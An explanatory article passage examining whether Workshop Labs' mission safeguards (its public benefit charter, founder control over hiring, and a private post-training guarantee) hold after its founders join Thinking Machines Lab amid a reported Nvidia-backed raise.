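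*Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. The details came from an existing investor, Andreessen Horowitz, and Thinking Machines had not announced a deal. Investors who put in that much will expect large returns, and Docker's question about OpenAI was about what happens to a mission under that kind of pressure. Still, training strong models is expensive, and raising billions does not prove that a company has abandoned its mission.

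### What became of the three safeguards

Workshop Labs' public benefit charter does not automatically bind a company that takes over its staff or technology. The July essay states a similar purpose but makes no legal commitment to it. Even a similar charter would be a weak protection. According to *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh its purpose against shareholders' returns and report to shareholders on that purpose at least every two years. No outsider has to review the report, and a simple majority of shareholders can drop the public benefit status.

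Judging by their titles, Drago and Laine also no longer control hiring for the mission. Drago had told Docker that "personnel is policy". At Workshop Labs he and Laine could choose the team, but Thinking Machines already had about 120 employees in March. It had also lost several of its own founders. The Next Web (2026) reported that Andrew Tulloch had gone to Meta, and that Barret Zoph and Luke Metz had returned to OpenAI. A source close to the company told Axios that it was still hiring more people from the top AI companies than it was losing to rivals. The departures show how quickly the people who set a company's direction can leave, though not that the remaining staff care less about the mission.

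Drago had put most weight on the technical guarantee, because it was meant to hold even if the people in charge changed. Workshop Labs brought experience of private post-training to the deal, so Thinking Machines could offer something similar. However, Thinking Machines' July essay does not mention encryption or sealed processors, and discusses control mainly in terms of who can own and train a model. Inkling's weights are open, so a firm with its own servers can also keep its data private by tuning the model without sending data to Thinking Machines. But a worker with only a laptop, the kind of person Drago had set out to protect, would probably still have to send their data to somebody else's computers.
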